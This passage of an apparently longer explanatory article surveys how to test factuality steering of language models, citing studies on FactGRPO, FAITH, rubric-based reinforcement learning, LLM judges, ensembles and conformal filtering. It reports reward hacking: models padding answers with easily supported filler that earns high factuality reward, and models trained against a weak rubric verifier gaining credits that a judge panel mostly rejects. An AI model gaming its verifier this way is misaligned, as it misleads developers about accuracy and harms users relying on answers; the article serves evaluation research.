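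| FAITH | 17.0% | 0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 37.2% |

Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant, and both appeared only when irrelevant claims didn't count. FAITH improved precision on biographies by writing a single short sentence about each person. FactGRPO raised F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, by 0.017.

About two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims. For biographies, each method except FAITH produced filler in between 178 and 223 of 490 answers. FAITH's answers were too short to hold much filler. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model generated a statement that it had no information on him, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. This answer received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1.

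Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These figures are upper bounds, because human auditors confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels. The original model's precision fell by similar amounts, so training did not create most of the filler. On general instructions, FactGRPO was slightly more precise than the original model before filtering (62.4% against 61.8%) but slightly less precise afterward (47.1% against 49.1%).

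The comparison tests the published scores more strictly than it tests the methods. The researchers trained each method only once, on a small model, and ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published training steps. They also had to omit FAITH's last stage, which uses retrieved evidence and accounts for most of the method's published gain.

### A weak verifier and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also studies training, and measures how a verifier's mistakes accumulate as a model learns to score well on it. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, for example that the answer should mention a drug's side effects. The verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met.

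The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but took no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and computed the share that all three panel members rejected.

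| Verifier | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training (medical, science) | New credits rejected by the panel, medical | New credits rejected by the panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3%, 19.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8%, 5.5% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first column is a share of all criteria and the others are shares of new credits, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-4o-mini on ordinary medical answers would have had little warning that most of its later credits would be wrong.

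On HealthBench, a separate set of medical rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end. But when the panel compared medical answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model to the strong-verifier model on 78.4% of prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85.

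The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, and little was on penalties for false statements. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76%, on criteria that reward content. Although HealthBench was independent of the training verifier, it encouraged the same fault, so it could not be used to detect that fault. The panel might also share some faults, since all its members are language models.

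### A test protocol

A fair test uses new questions and compares the steered and unsteered systems on each one. The judge should work differently from the steering classifier. If an entailment model did the steering, for example, the judge could be known answers or a person with web access. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) is a good example. It used one learned metric only for selection, then evaluated the results with five others, including two that match words or characters, and with human ratings for one language pair. Given what Pombal and colleagues found, the two matching metrics and the human ratings are more informative than the other metrics.

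A second judge can also show how much the first one misses. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) trained a model to write better-supported summaries of hospital stays. According to the verifier used in training, the share of unsupported claims halved, from 1.94% to 0.93%. According to GPT-4o, it fell from 11.17% to 10.22%. Both measured a drop of about one percentage point, but GPT-4o flagged about nine more claims per 100 than the verifier did, both before and after training. By GPT-4o's count, unsupported claims fell by less than a tenth, so it would be misleading to say that training halved them.

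Human raters should compare each answer that steering changed with the original, without knowing which is which. With reranking, they can skip the many answers that stay the same, since these can't contribute to the gain. Weighted decoding changes almost every text, so raters have to check a random sample of pairs instead. They should report errors fixed (F) and errors introduced (B) separately, because an average can hide many new errors. In the October comparison, FactGRPO's reinforcement learning corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and spoiled 42. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 74% of the time. Over N questions, the gain is (F − B)/N, with a standard error of roughly √(F + B)/N, which is usually much smaller than the error from comparing two separate sets of questions.

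Correlation with human scores is a poor substitute for these counts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing answers by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Ties caused much of the problem, since GPT-5 gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time. On a separate set of pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

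The test should cover several selection strengths, including some beyond the planned setting, to show whether accuracy has begun to fall. This need not take much more work, because smaller pools drawn from a single pool of 64 answers per question show what best-of-4 and best-of-16 would return. Best-of-16 returns one of the ten highest-scoring answers in the full pool about 96% of the time, so people can concentrate on checking those ten.

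The outputs being compared also have to match in length and coverage. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO's correct answers rose from 34 to 52 and its wrong answers from about 154 to 534, because the model attempted more questions. For short answers, evaluators can adjust the refusal thresholds until both systems decline equally often. For long answers, they can request a fixed length and count the relevant supported claims. The hospital-summary experiment did something similar and found that the number of claims per summary hardly changed.

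The last comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same amount of computation. For short answers, this is usually a majority vote among the generator's samples. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows that the result depends on the task. On Countdown, a number puzzle, a verifier cut the vote's selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1%. On school mathematics problems where most samples were right, the vote was correct 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. For a biography, where a simple vote isn't possible, the system could return the sample whose claims the other samples repeat most often.

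A fair baseline uses as much computation as the verifier, but that amount depends on which tokens are counted. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking one problem took about 45,000 output tokens and 72,000 input tokens, while one attempt at solving it took about 5,300 and 800. The baseline should therefore get eight attempts if only output tokens count, or 19 if both count. When the baseline answered only if all eight attempts agreed, it was right on 29 of 35 problems (83%), compared with 88% for the verifier, a difference small enough to be chance.

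If the verifier is a capable model, evaluators should also test how well it answers the questions alone. In *Selecting or Solving?*, a verifier choosing among eight answers about short videos was right 87.2% of the time, eight points better than a majority vote. It was right about one point more often without seeing the candidates, so they had added nothing. On a harder collection, another verifier scored 62.0% when choosing, compared with 54.1% alone and 58.9% for the majority vote, so selection did help there.

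The invented results below are for two rerankers tested on 500 questions. Both raise the classifier's mean score by the same amount with n = 16.

| Measure | Unsteered | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering classifier's mean score | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Errors fixed, errors introduced | | 58, 14 | 41, 38 |
| Correct answers at n = 4 | 300 | 331 | 312 |
| Correct answers at n = 16 | 300 | 344 | 303 |
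| Correct answers at n = 64 | 300 | 348 | 281 |
| Relevant supported claims per answer | 12.0 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Majority vote with the same computation | | 325 | 325 |

System A gains 8.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.7, keeps nearly all the useful detail and beats the vote. System B's gain of three answers could easily be chance, it leaves out more than a quarter of the supported claims, and a plain vote would do better. System B does best at n = 4, so a developer who tested only n = 16 might wrongly conclude that the classifier is useless. But even at n = 4, it does worse than a vote over more samples would.

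### Which failures the remedies address

Combining classifiers reduces errors that only one of them makes. To test how much this helps, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so all nine carried only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Some of those answers may be reasonable readings, since the correct label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed with each other. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similarly that ten other judges carried only as much information as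 about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families and prompts.

Steering against several classifiers can still exploit the errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined five reward models and found that the ensemble was harder to exploit than any single model, especially when the models were pretrained separately. Yet summarisers trained against such ensembles for factual consistency still wrote summaries that were too short, because every model rewarded brevity. Pessimistic selection has a similar limit, since it discounts unusual answers and so can miss popular misconceptions.

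Checking claims against retrieved evidence helps catch errors that a generator keeps repeating, which sampling can't reveal, but the results depend on what the search finds. When the October comparison rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the original model to above it. In an audit of VeriScore's web-based labels, where both auditors agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Retrieval also doesn't address filler, because filler claims are easy to support.

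Confident wording and word overlap don't affect an exact rule, such as a calculator for sums or a database lookup for dates. But an exact rule can't check claims outside its scope, as LettucePrevent's rule for numbers showed. Rules may be most useful as a second opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that a different kind of check can add most of its value on the few questions where a panel is nearly evenly split, and that average measures of independence don't capture this. The paper cites a system that calls a logic solver only when five models split three to two. But such a system never calls the solver when all the models share a mistake.

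Allowing abstention handles the case where every candidate is false, but the reward for abstaining has to be set carefully. KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 3p − 1 for answering, so declining has the higher expected reward when p is below two thirds. With the published settings, the retrained model still declined only 0.2% of questions by the end of training, but four runs with other settings ended with the model declining at least 96%. A reranker with the same scoring would abstain whenever it estimated p to be below two thirds, and it would answer wrongly where the verifier was overconfident.

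Conformal filtering is a more formal version that deletes doubtful claims instead of whole answers. Suppose people have fact-checked 99 answers. For each one, the developer finds the lowest score threshold that removes every false claim, then uses the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds. A new answer filtered at that threshold has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, if it comes from the same distribution as the 99.

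*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tested that condition by setting the threshold on claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims among the calibration answers brought factuality back to the target, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers with no claims. The guarantee counts an empty answer as free of errors, so the researchers also report how often any text remains after filtering and whether it contains enough to answer the question.
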